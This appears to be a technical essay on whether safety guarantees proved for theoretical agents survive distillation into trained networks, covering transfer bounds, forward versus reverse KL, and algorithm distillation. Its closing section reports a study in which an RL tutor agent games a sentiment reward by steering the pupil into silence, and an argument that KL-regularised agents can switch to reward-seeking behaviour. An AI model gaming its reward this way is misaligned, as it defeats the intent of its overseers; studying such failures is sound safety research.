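# Preserving a Teacher Agent's Safety Properties When Distilling It into a Trained Network

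## Why a provably safe agent gets replaced by a network trained to imitate it

In machine learning, distillation replaces a slow or bulky system, called the teacher, with a faster one, called the student, that behaves in much the same way. The student is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the teacher's. Engineers mostly use distillation to reduce computing costs. In AI safety, it can also provide a runnable substitute for an agent that exists only in theory. Theorists can define agents (systems that repeatedly observe and act) and prove that they behave safely under stated assumptions, but they can rarely run them. A network trained to imitate such an agent can be run, but whether it keeps the safety properties the theorists proved is a separate and mostly unsettled question.

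Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, defines a *policy* as a rule that gives, for each state of the environment, a probability for every available action. An agent rarely sees the full state, so its policy often works from the *history*, the record of what it has observed and done so far. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run. A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state comes up over many runs under that policy. For example, a careful driver is nearly always in the middle of the lane, while a learner who drifts is on the gravel shoulder more often, so their state distributions differ even on the same road.

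The simplest way to copy a policy is supervised imitation. One records the teacher's runs as pairs of situation and action, treats each action as correct for its situation, and trains the student to make that action more probable. The teacher can be a person, a scripted controller or another trained policy. Santana treats it as an oracle that supplies the correct action on request without revealing how it chose that action. Distillation usually passes on more than the chosen action. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) describes the student as learning to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over actions. A distribution of 70% "brake" and 30% "swerve" gives the student more information than a record of "brake" alone.

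### A short history

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a small network, ALVINN, to steer a vehicle from camera images by copying a human driver. NVIDIA did the same with a much larger network in 2016. No one had proved anything about the human drivers' safety, so the networks had no safety guarantee to preserve.

A separate line of work aimed to reduce the computation needed to run models. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models improves accuracy, but every query has to pass through all of them. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that such an ensemble could be compressed into a single model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea with a different compression technique and used it to improve the acoustic model of a heavily used commercial system. Later that year, Rusu and colleagues (2015), in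 *Policy Distillation*, applied it to game-playing agents. They compressed policies for single games into smaller networks, built agents that could play several games, and stabilized training by distilling the best policy found so far. A student could even outscore its teacher, which is useful in games but also shows that the student behaves differently, so a theorem about the teacher may not apply to it.

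Alignment researchers took up distillation because the overseers they trust most are slow. Paul Christiano's amplification schemes repeatedly distil a person assisted by many copies of a model into one faster model. A newer proposal, Scientist AI, replaces an ideal reasoner with a network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a network whose answer to a question approximates the probability that exact Bayesian reasoning would give. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this approach, comparing a network's single pass to fast, intuitive human thinking, which can be incoherent, and brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

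### Two teachers from theory

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world responds to actions and gives each one a weight. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis had assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that average. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is a Bayesian agent whose list contains every computable environment. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. Solomonoff induction is the version without actions, which only predicts. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) recounts a theorem that its expected squared prediction errors, added up over an endless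 sequence, total at most K ln 2, where K is now the length of the shortest program for the true source. For a 1,000-bit source, that limit is about 693. Good prediction doesn't by itself make an agent's actions safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) offers one way to use prediction for safety, which is to bound the probability that a candidate action violates a safety specification and reject the action if that probability is too high.

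The Solomonoff theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. That is hard to believe in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, weakens the assumption by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, for example by requiring every odd-numbered bit to be zero without constraining the even ones. The agent calculates each action's expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action, then takes the action with the highest result. This weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret in this setting earns, on average, at least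 about as much as the best worst-case value among the hypotheses that are true of its environment.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms. Arm one paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm two with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent had no reason to think any value in those ranges was more likely than another. It pulled arm two, which had the better worst case (0.4 against 0.3). In a harsher test, the better-paying arm was usually also a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. A Bayesian agent that began 99% sure the world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 0.65, compared with 0.04 for the infra-Bayesian agent, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior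 did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution was a disadvantage when 99% of worlds were safe. Its median shortfall against the best policy was then 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

### Why nobody runs them as written

Grau-Moya and colleagues list three infinities that obstruct Solomonoff induction: there are infinitely many programs, some of them loop forever, and outputs can be infinitely long. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that by default it is not even limit computable, which means that no procedure can produce a sequence of guesses at its next action that always settles on the right one. A computable substitute also cannot be as good everywhere, because a short program can run any computable predictor and always output the symbol it rated less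 likely. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's stronger conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the original's optimality properties.

Those results concern unlimited horizons and unlimited lists of programs. If we cap the length of the programs, their running time and the number of steps, the ideal becomes computable but hopelessly slow. With a cap of 100 bits, for example, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bit strings to try. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first feasible approximation by sampling possible futures and using a much narrower family of hypotheses.

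Infra-Bayesian agents face this obstacle even in finite problems. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents a polynomial-time learner for one special case, where the actions and the outcomes each fill a ball and linear equations relate the two. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex (a triangle generalised to more dimensions), the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as it grows. Finding the best action is NP-hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis.

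Where a slow version of the teacher exists, engineers can run it offline, store its decisions and train a network on them. Grau-Moya and colleagues used a neater method that never runs the teacher. They drew random programs, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. The network has no access to the program, so it can do no better than average the predictions of all the programs that fit the symbols so far, weighted by plausibility, which is the Bayesian prediction. Training a network once to replace a computation that the teacher would repeat at every step is called amortization. On a simpler family of sources with a known optimal predictor, their largest networks matched that predictor. Reaching Solomonoff induction would require a network that can represent the target and a training process that can find it, and they themselves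 call those assumptions unrealistic.

### The theorem is about the teacher

People deploy the student rather than the teacher. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, after an exchange with Kosoy, Byrnes sensibly suggests proving theorems about the Bayesian agent as a benchmark, then proving others about how the algorithm actually used performs relative to it. The second task is the hard one. Kosoy remarks in the same exchange that little can be proved about deep Q-learning, a standard way of training game-playing networks, because "we understand deep learning so poorly". In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) describes even the basic questions, such as how far a model can be distilled and how much data that takes, as largely open.

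Suppose a teacher agent makes T = 100 decisions per run. Each decision receives a penalty between 0 and 1, so the total penalty for a run is at most 100. A theorem guarantees that the teacher causes a catastrophe with probability at most 10⁻⁹ per run. Engineers train a student, compare it with the teacher in situations that the teacher reaches, and find that the student's decision differs from the teacher's with probability 10⁻⁴.

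By the usual standards of machine learning, 99.99% agreement is excellent, but over 100 decisions it still allows the student to depart from the teacher in up to one run in a hundred. That is ten million times the catastrophe rate that the theorem permits. Most of those departures may well be harmless, but we can't tell from either the theorem or the measured agreement. Testing is a poor substitute for proof at this scale, because showing with 95% confidence that the student's own catastrophe rate is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion runs without a single catastrophe.

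### Where student and teacher come apart

The teacher's safety guarantee may not hold for the student if the student is too inaccurate, faces different situations, or reaches its answers by a different procedure.

How much a student's inaccuracy matters depends on where it occurs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a student whose training loss is within η bits of the best possible, with the ideal Bayesian predictor as teacher. Averaged over environments weighted by the teacher's prior, the student's extra squared error is at most η ln 2, but in a single environment with prior weight w it can be of the order of η/w. In a numerical example of their construction, η is 0.01 bits and the student copies the teacher except after one opening sequence, to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a million. After that opening, the student guesses at random for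 10,000 steps. This raises the loss by at most a millionth of 10,000 bits, or 0.01 bits, which is within the limit. In a deterministic environment that always starts with this opening, each guess adds a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000. With a horizon of 100 decisions, guessing at random for the rest of the run would add at most 0.0001 bits to the loss. Gradient descent may never produce such a student, but a low average loss does not rule one out, because an average can hide errors in rare events such as catastrophes.

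The student's mistakes also change which states it encounters. The figure of 10⁻⁴ holds for the teacher's state distribution. One departure can put the student in a state the teacher never reaches, where nobody has measured the student's behavior. Further mistakes can follow, so in bad cases the total cost grows with the square of the horizon. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a nearly deterministic teacher visits only a small part of the state space, even when its own training has prepared it for the rest. A student trained on the teacher's runs gets no examples of what the teacher learned to do elsewhere. The theorem doesn't cover the student's runs either, because it bounds harm only along runs in which the teacher makes every decision.

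A student can also match the teacher's answers while using a different method. In the slot-machine problem, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that simply averages over the two ranges also pulls arm two, because 0.6 beats 0.5. No record of decisions in that problem, however long, would distinguish it from the infra-Bayesian agent. If arm one's range changes to 0.45–0.65, the infra-Bayesian agent switches to arm one, whose worst case of 0.45 beats 0.4, while the averaging agent stays with arm two, because 0.6 beats 0.55. Training never covers every input, and on the inputs it misses, the student's behaviour depends on the procedure it learned, which may even serve a different objective from the teacher's. The infra-Bayesian guarantee also depends on the procedure, because it holds only for an agent that takes a minimum over a set of distributions. A network trained on that agent's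 choices may not represent that set or take that minimum.

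## Stating the teacher's guarantee in a form a student can inherit

A safety theorem might prove that a teacher does little damage on average, that it rarely causes a disaster, that it never takes a certain action, or that it learns to behave well wherever it starts. A student can be close enough to its teacher to keep one of these properties and still lose another, so the first step is to state which one the theorem guarantees.

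### Five kinds of guarantee

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety requirement for an agent. Some limit an average, some limit a probability, and some must hold with certainty.

If each decision has a cost, and a run's cost is the sum over its decisions, a bound on expected cost limits the average cost of a run. It doesn't limit the cost of any single run. An average of 1 could mean a cost of 1 every time, or a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the rest.

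A bound on the probability of an unsafe event limits the fraction of runs that reach an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although a suitable cost limit can imply it. The chance of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding the expected number to 0.01 also holds the chance to 0.01. Holding the chance to 0.01 does not do the same for the expected number, since a robot that enters the unsafe area in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run.

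A rule that applies in every state, such as "never open the valve while the tank is hot", forbids an action outright. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on a running total becomes a rule of this kind if the agent tracks how much of the limit remains. For example, a robot with a lifetime allowance of 10 units of radiation may take any step that exposes it to no more than it has left. A student that receives only the camera image, without the running total, can't follow that rule however much data it is trained on.

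The last two kinds of guarantee are broader. A guarantee over a set of environments holds in every environment in the set, as the infra-Bayesian guarantees do. A regret bound applies to an agent that keeps learning. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. The bound limits how fast total regret grows, so the agent may do badly at first as long as it improves quickly enough.

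### The transfer inequality

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Let P be the distribution over whole runs when the teacher makes the decisions, Q the distribution when the student makes them, and d the distance between the two. For any event E, such as a catastrophe,

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + d.

This follows directly from the definition. The hard part is finding d, because single decisions are much easier to compare than distributions over whole runs.

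If the student's distribution over actions is always within ε of the teacher's given the same history, then d is at most Tε, where T is the horizon. The proof uses a coupling, which runs two random processes with shared chance so that they agree as often as possible. It relies on the fact, also used in the appendix to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), that if two distributions are α apart in total variation, one can draw a pair of samples, one from each, that match with probability 1 − α.

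1. Start the teacher and the student in the same state, and let the environment use the same random draws for both.
2. At each decision, draw the two actions as a pair that matches with probability at least 1 − ε. While every pair so far has matched, the two agents have identical histories.
3. All T pairs match with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the chance of any mismatch is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is no more than Tε.
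4. If every pair matches, the two runs are the same run, and E happens in both or in neither. The probabilities of E can therefore differ by at most the chance of a mismatch.

The error only needs to average ε or less over the teacher's runs, not stay below ε at every state, because the first mismatch always occurs at a state the teacher's own run has reached. Testing the student on the teacher's states therefore gives a valid bound. The test doesn't need to cover what the student does after the first mismatch, because the proof assumes the worst from then on. For a deterministic teacher, ε is the rate at which the student picks a different action. For a teacher that randomizes, counting disagreements overstates ε, because even identical policies can sample different actions. If both choose by flipping a fair coin, for example, they disagree half the time.

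For the student that departs from its teacher once in 10,000 decisions, d over a run of 100 decisions is at most 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01, so the teacher's catastrophe bound of 10⁻⁹ becomes about 10⁻² for the student. No proof from the same assumptions can give a tighter bound, because they also allow a student that copies the teacher exactly except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering the catastrophe at each decision. That student's catastrophe rate is almost 1%.

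To keep the student's bound at 2 × 10⁻⁹, the per-decision error would have to be about 10⁻¹¹. Confirming an error that small by testing would take about as many runs as measuring the student's catastrophe rate directly, and the slow teacher would have to make every decision in those runs. Training usually minimizes a KL divergence instead of total variation, but the KL divergence bounds total variation through Pinsker's inequality, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives as TV² ≤ KL/2.

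### What average closeness preserves

Expected costs carry over well if the total cost of a run has a ceiling. When that total lies between 0 and C, the student's expected cost is at most the teacher's plus C × d. For example, with a ceiling of 100 and d = 0.01, if the teacher averages 5, the student averages at most 6. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard version of this result for rewards. The student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about the largest possible total reward times the horizon T times the per-decision error. If every decision can earn or lose up to 1, the largest total is T, so the bound grows with T².

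Adding 0.01 to a probability of 10⁻⁹ is another matter. A rare-event bound needs closeness in ratio, not in difference. Suppose that the student never gives any action more than 1.0001 times the probability that the teacher gives it. Then no run of 100 decisions is more than 1.0001¹⁰⁰, or about 1.01, times as likely under the student, and 10⁻⁹ becomes at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁹. Unfortunately this has to hold for every action in every history, including actions that the teacher almost never takes, and no realistic amount of sampling can establish it. (A conservative imitator, which asks the teacher whenever plausible models of it disagree, can keep unlikely events unlikely by another route.)

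Rules that must hold in every state transfer even less well. If the teacher never takes action A, the student can still take it in up to 1% of runs under the inequality. Most networks turn scores into probabilities with a function that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a student that samples its actions will eventually break the rule. The rule also applies in states that the teacher never visits. When a program can check the rule from the state and the action alone, it is better to block the action in ordinary code than to rely on the student having learned the rule.

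A guarantee on expected loss doesn't carry over when the loss is unbounded, because C × d is finite only if C is. At d = 0.01, a failure with a loss of one million can add 10,000 to the expected loss, and one with a loss of one billion can add 10 million.

Abram Demski raises a related problem in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, which is that even very rare errors can fall at the worst possible moment. Suppose each run has 100 decisions, and one run in a hundred contains a single decision where a mistake would be catastrophic. These critical decisions are one in 10,000 of the total. A student that gets all of them wrong and every other decision right has an average error of 10⁻⁴, the same as a student that makes harmless slips at random in one decision in 10,000. Demski suggests weighting each error by the importance of the moment. This would distinguish the two students and is clearly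 the better measure for safety, but someone first has to work out which decisions matter.

### Copying a snapshot and copying a learner

Wachi and colleagues distinguish between algorithms that respect a safety limit throughout learning and those that meet it only once learning has converged. If the guarantee is of the second kind and the environment stays the same, the finished policy is the right thing to copy. A regret bound is harder to copy because it describes how the agent improves.

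Suppose a teacher's regret after T decisions is at most √T. The bound is 10 after 100 decisions and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret allowed per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the teacher plays one slot machine until it settles on the left arm, and a student is trained only on what the teacher does from then on, the student learns to pull the left arm. On another machine, where the left arm pays 0.2 less than the right, the teacher would switch to the right arm after some experimenting. The student keeps pulling the left arm, and after 10,000 pulls its regret is 2,000, compared with the teacher's bound of 100.

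Copying the learner means training the student on the teacher's entire learning histories, including its poor early attempts, so that it predicts the teacher's next action from everything that has happened so far. This method is called algorithm distillation, and *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as ordinary supervised imitation of an algorithm. The student's weights stay fixed after training, so it can learn about a new task only from the history in its input. The transfer inequality still applies formally, but T now counts every decision in the teacher's learning history.

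Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove that a teacher's regret bound can carry over to a trained student. One of their teachers is LinUCB, which chooses among options by making an optimistic estimate of each one's reward. They show that some transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), with a number of layers that grows roughly as √T, keeps the ratio of its action probabilities to LinUCB's close to 1 in every history of up to T steps. This closeness would preserve even bounds on rare events. But they prove only that training finds a network that is close on average. Apart from factors that don't depend on T, the trained student's regret is at most about √T plus T²√(L/n), where n is the number of training histories and L measures the variety of networks that training can choose from. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a teacher that the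 network can represent almost exactly, and training that finds the best fit to the data.

In their bound, L can be as large as about T³·⁵. If we ignore constants and logarithms, getting the second term below √T takes about T⁶·⁵ histories, or 10¹³ when T = 100.

Experiments have succeeded with far less. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) trained students on 1,000 histories of UCB, a simpler relative of LinUCB, playing slot machines for 100 pulls. On 100 new machines, the students' regret was about as low as the teacher's. The researchers then interrupted each run halfway through with irrelevant, unrewarded moves. A student with a short input window lost access to its earlier pulls and had to explore again. One with a long window handled 50 irrelevant moves, the number in its training data, but did much worse with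 100 or 200. A third design, which compresses old history into a fixed-size memory, matched UCB at all three lengths. How a student stores its history can therefore determine whether it keeps the regret bound, even with the same teacher and much the same data.

### Could an imitator have continued AlphaZero's improvement?

The AI alignment theorists Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth have debated how far such copying can go. Wyeth proposed training a network by pure imitation to replace a person working with an AI advisor, then repeating the process. Byrnes objected that imitation captures what a person can do today but not how that person would figure out new things over months. Wyeth answered that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too.

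Byrnes's test case was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. It searches thousands of positions before each move and uses the results to adjust a network of some 30 million parameters. Byrnes granted that a snapshot of AlphaZero is easy to copy. But suppose engineers stop it at a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train a transformer on the complete record of how it got there. Byrnes was confident that the transformer, with its weights frozen and no self-play, could not go on to reach 3500. Wyeth agreed about present systems but thought a future imitator could do so without AlphaZero's own search and training procedure, if it had a chess simulator and about as many practice games as AlphaZero had.

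In March 2026, Byrnes explained his reasons more fully in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. The teacher improves through millions of successive changes to its weights, each building on the last. A student with frozen weights has to reproduce the effect of all these changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its input. Solomonoff induction could do this because its hypotheses include the teacher's program, but a transformer can only converge on the closest computation it is able to perform. Several commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them back, which lets it reason for many more steps than it has layers. Byrnes answered that the model still has to interpret the notes from scratch each time using the same unchanged weights, and that this fails when each new idea depends on a long chain of earlier ones.

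Wyeth's best argument is that imitation is a training objective and doesn't limit what sort of program the student is. A student could update its own weights as it runs, and imitation could select the update rule. Byrnes accepted this in principle, saying that if engineers can write down a family of learning algorithms that includes the teacher's, imitation can find the right one. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can write down such a family and whether searching it would be practical. Byrnes also warned against simply adding another learning mechanism to a finished imitator. A Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it keeps learning from the score.

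The experiments so far don't settle whether a student learns to improve the way its teacher does. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) gives the usual argument for algorithm distillation, that a student can't predict the next action in a learning history without approximating the teacher's improvement step. Byrnes objects that a student can also predict well by memorizing the good strategies the teacher eventually found. To distinguish the two, he suggests cutting off the training data while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the student improves past that point. One commenter reported that a small recurrent network trained on 50 steps of UCB kept learning through step 100.

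That is a real but easy case of copying a learner, because UCB needs only a count and an average for each arm, and a fixed network can compute those from the history in any order. AlphaZero's knowledge is stored in millions of weights that depend on the order of training, so Byrnes's scepticism looks well founded there, at least for students with frozen weights. An ideal Bayesian teacher falls somewhere in between. Its learning rule is fully written down, so engineers could in principle build it into the student, but running that rule takes too much computation.

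### When the guarantee covers many environments

The transfer inequality applies to each environment separately, using the distance between student and teacher in that environment. To inherit a guarantee over a whole set of environments, the student has to be close to the teacher in all of them, even the one where they differ most.

Matching the teacher in one environment is little evidence that the student will match it in others. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that an alarm goes off during every shift in the second, and the teacher stops moving when it hears the alarm. A student can match the teacher perfectly in the first warehouse and keep driving when the alarm goes off in the second. Averaging over environments has the problem that Li and Teng's student illustrated. If the average distance is 0.01 over 1,000 equally weighted environments, the student may still differ completely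 from the teacher in ten of them, and the teacher's theorem also covers those ten. Lin and colleagues' regret bound for the student has this weakness because it is an average over a prior distribution of environments.

The training histories therefore matter as much as the amount of training. Ma and colleagues point out that even an ideal student matches the teacher only on histories that can occur in the training data. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable. For example, if no task in the data changes partway through, the student has no examples of the teacher adapting to a change.

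In Lin and colleagues' theorem, the error bound also depends on who collects the histories. It grows with the square root of a ratio that compares the teacher's histories with those in the data. If the teacher collects the data, the ratio is 1. If a simpler program collects it by picking at random between two actions, and a deterministic teacher then labels each situation with the right one, the ratio doubles with every decision. After 100 decisions the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, and the error bound is about 10¹⁵ times larger than if the teacher had collected the data.

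### A worked statement

Demski wants safety arguments to end in a claim such as "X has an extremely low probability of happening". For a student, the claim also has to name its assumptions, the situations it covers and the allowance it makes for imperfect copying. Suppose that engineers run the 100-decision teacher 100,000 times in one warehouse, ask the student what it would have done at each of the ten million decisions, and find at least one disagreement in 995 of the runs. They could then write:

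- Property: in a run of 100 decisions, the student causes one of the catastrophes on the attached list with probability at most 0.0105.
- Assumptions: the teacher's theorem holds in this warehouse, and the program that engineers tested against is the agent in the theorem, not an approximation to it. The warehouse responds only to the actions taken, not to which agent takes them or how fast. Nobody changes the student's weights, or the way it picks actions, after the test.
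- Situations covered: runs of up to 100 decisions in this warehouse, with starting conditions drawn in the same way as in the test. The claim does not extend to other warehouses or to longer runs. At the same error rate, a run of 1,000 decisions would raise the allowance to nearly 0.1.
- Tolerance: the total variation distance between the student's runs and the teacher's is at most 0.0105, with 95% confidence. The teacher's own 10⁻⁹ is too small to affect the total.

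## Choosing between forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual training loss in distillation, compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under Q. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, so we have to choose a direction. Forward KL, KL(teacher || student), averages over what the teacher does and is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher does. Reverse KL, KL(student || teacher), averages over what the student does and is large when the student does things the teacher rarely does.

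### A teacher with two peaks

Suppose a car has to get past an obstacle. The teacher steers about 4 degrees left half the time and about 4 degrees right the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on each side. The car hits the obstacle if it steers within 1 degree of straight ahead, which the teacher does 0.13% of the time. The student can only represent a single bell curve.

The bell curve with the lowest forward KL has the teacher's overall mean and variance. It is centred straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 4.1 degrees, and it hits the obstacle 19% of the time. The curve with the lowest reverse KL sits almost exactly on one of the teacher's two peaks. It is as safe as the teacher here, but it always passes the obstacle on the same side. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) plots a similar contrast and uses the standard terms "mode-covering" for forward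 KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak.

### From one decision to a whole run

The probability of a run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. In the ratio of a run's probabilities under the teacher and the student, the environment's part cancels, and taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. The KL divergence over a run is therefore the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the teacher's histories for forward KL and the student's for reverse KL. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives this chain rule for language models, where each decision is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word).

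A total of 0.01 nats over 100 decisions averages 0.0001 nats per decision. Engineers can measure the total forward KL on stored runs of the teacher. To measure the total reverse KL, which *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the trajectory reverse-KL risk, they have to run the student and get the teacher's probabilities in the situations the student reaches.

### What each direction allows for a one-in-a-billion event

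Let the teacher cause a catastrophe with probability p = 10⁻⁹ per run, and the student with probability q. Sort all possible runs into those with a catastrophe and those without. Merging outcomes in this way can't increase a KL divergence, so if the divergence over a run is at most D, then

- forward KL requires p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D;
- reverse KL requires q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ D.

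In the forward case, the first term is around 10⁻⁸, so we can drop it. That leaves −ln(1 − q) ≤ D, or q ≤ 1 − e⁻ᴰ, so q is at most 1.0% for D = 0.01 and 9.5% for D = 0.1.

In the reverse case, (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, so the condition becomes q[ln(q/10⁻⁹) − 1] ≤ D. We can solve it by trial. At q = 0.0008, the left side is 0.0008 × (13.59 − 1) ≈ 0.0101, so the limit for D = 0.01 is just under 0.08%. At q = 0.0068, it is 0.0068 × (15.73 − 1) ≈ 0.1002, so the limit for D = 0.1 is about 0.7%.

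| Divergence over a run | Student's limit under forward KL | Student's limit under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Reverse KL is clearly better here, but its limit of 0.08% is still about 800,000 times the teacher's rate. The limit depends only logarithmically on that rate, so a teacher that is a billion times safer, with p = 10⁻¹⁸, lowers it only to 0.03%. The same divergence cannot give a tighter limit, because a student that raises the catastrophe's probability to the limit and otherwise copies the teacher has exactly the allowed divergence. Keeping the student at 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the teacher's rate, requires a reverse KL below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats or a forward KL below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the choice of direction hardly matters at that scale.

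If the teacher never takes an action, p is zero, and any finite reverse KL guarantees that the student never takes it either. Forward KL gives no such guarantee, since with D = 0.01 the student may still take the action in 1% of runs. But the reverse KL guarantee is hard to use because most networks give every action some probability. If the teacher's probability is exactly zero, reverse KL then stays infinite however long training lasts, unless engineers also block the action in code, and that block is enough to enforce the rule by itself.

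Estimates from samples can also miss a rare catastrophe. If a student causes the catastrophe in one run in 10,000, this adds only about 0.001 nats to the reverse KL, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such run.

### A teacher that sometimes asks for help

Reverse KL does badly when safety depends on something the teacher does only occasionally. Suppose the teacher asks a person for help 5% of the time in some state. A student that never asks, but keeps the other actions in proportion, gives each of them 1/0.95 times the teacher's probability. Its reverse KL in that state is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, while its forward KL is infinite.

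If the state comes up in one run in ten, never asking for help there adds only 0.005 nats to the reverse KL over a run, so the student could still pass a test with a limit of 0.01 nats. A real network would give asking some tiny probability, so its forward KL would be finite but still large. At one request in a million, the forward KL is 0.49 nats in that state and 0.049 over a run, nearly five times the limit. The same goes for anything else the teacher does only some of the time, such as slowing down, double-checking or refusing, because reverse KL limits what the student adds to the teacher's behaviour, and forward KL is needed to limit what the student drops.

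### Closeness to a model of a trusted policy

Developers also use reverse KL when they train language models with reinforcement learning. They reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty for KL(new policy || base policy), where the base policy is a network trained to predict human text. They hope the penalty will keep the new policy from doing anything people wouldn't do. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can fail for a capable agent, because the base policy is only a model of people.

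Training the base policy on human behaviour makes KL(people || base) small, and the penalty makes KL(new || base) small, but even together they don't limit KL(new || people). Suppose people never take some action, the base policy takes it 0.5% of the time, and the new policy copies the base policy exactly. The first divergence is 0.005 nats, the second is zero and the third is infinite. The same problem arises when you distil a safe teacher with forward KL and then use the result as the reference for further training.

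Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict people's actions.

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the imitator's list contains a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. Its starting weight is therefore at least about 2⁻ᐃ times the original's.
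3. Until the event happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data lowers the twin's weight relative to the original's.
4. After the event, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about 2⁻ᐃ. An agent can switch to it for a one-time cost of about Δ bits, however long it then carries on.

With Δ = 30, the KL divergence is about 21 nats, regardless of how careful the people were. More data helps only by using up the simplest events, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation instead doesn't solve the problem, because the only actions that become more probable are those with the highest expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

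The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as the base policy. An agent wrote a tutor's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the pupil's, and the agent earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the pupil's replies as positive. The researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the pupil reliably earned a neutral score of 0.5. It used much of the 20 nats in the first few turns, after which Mixtral was also likely to predict silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's tutoring better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

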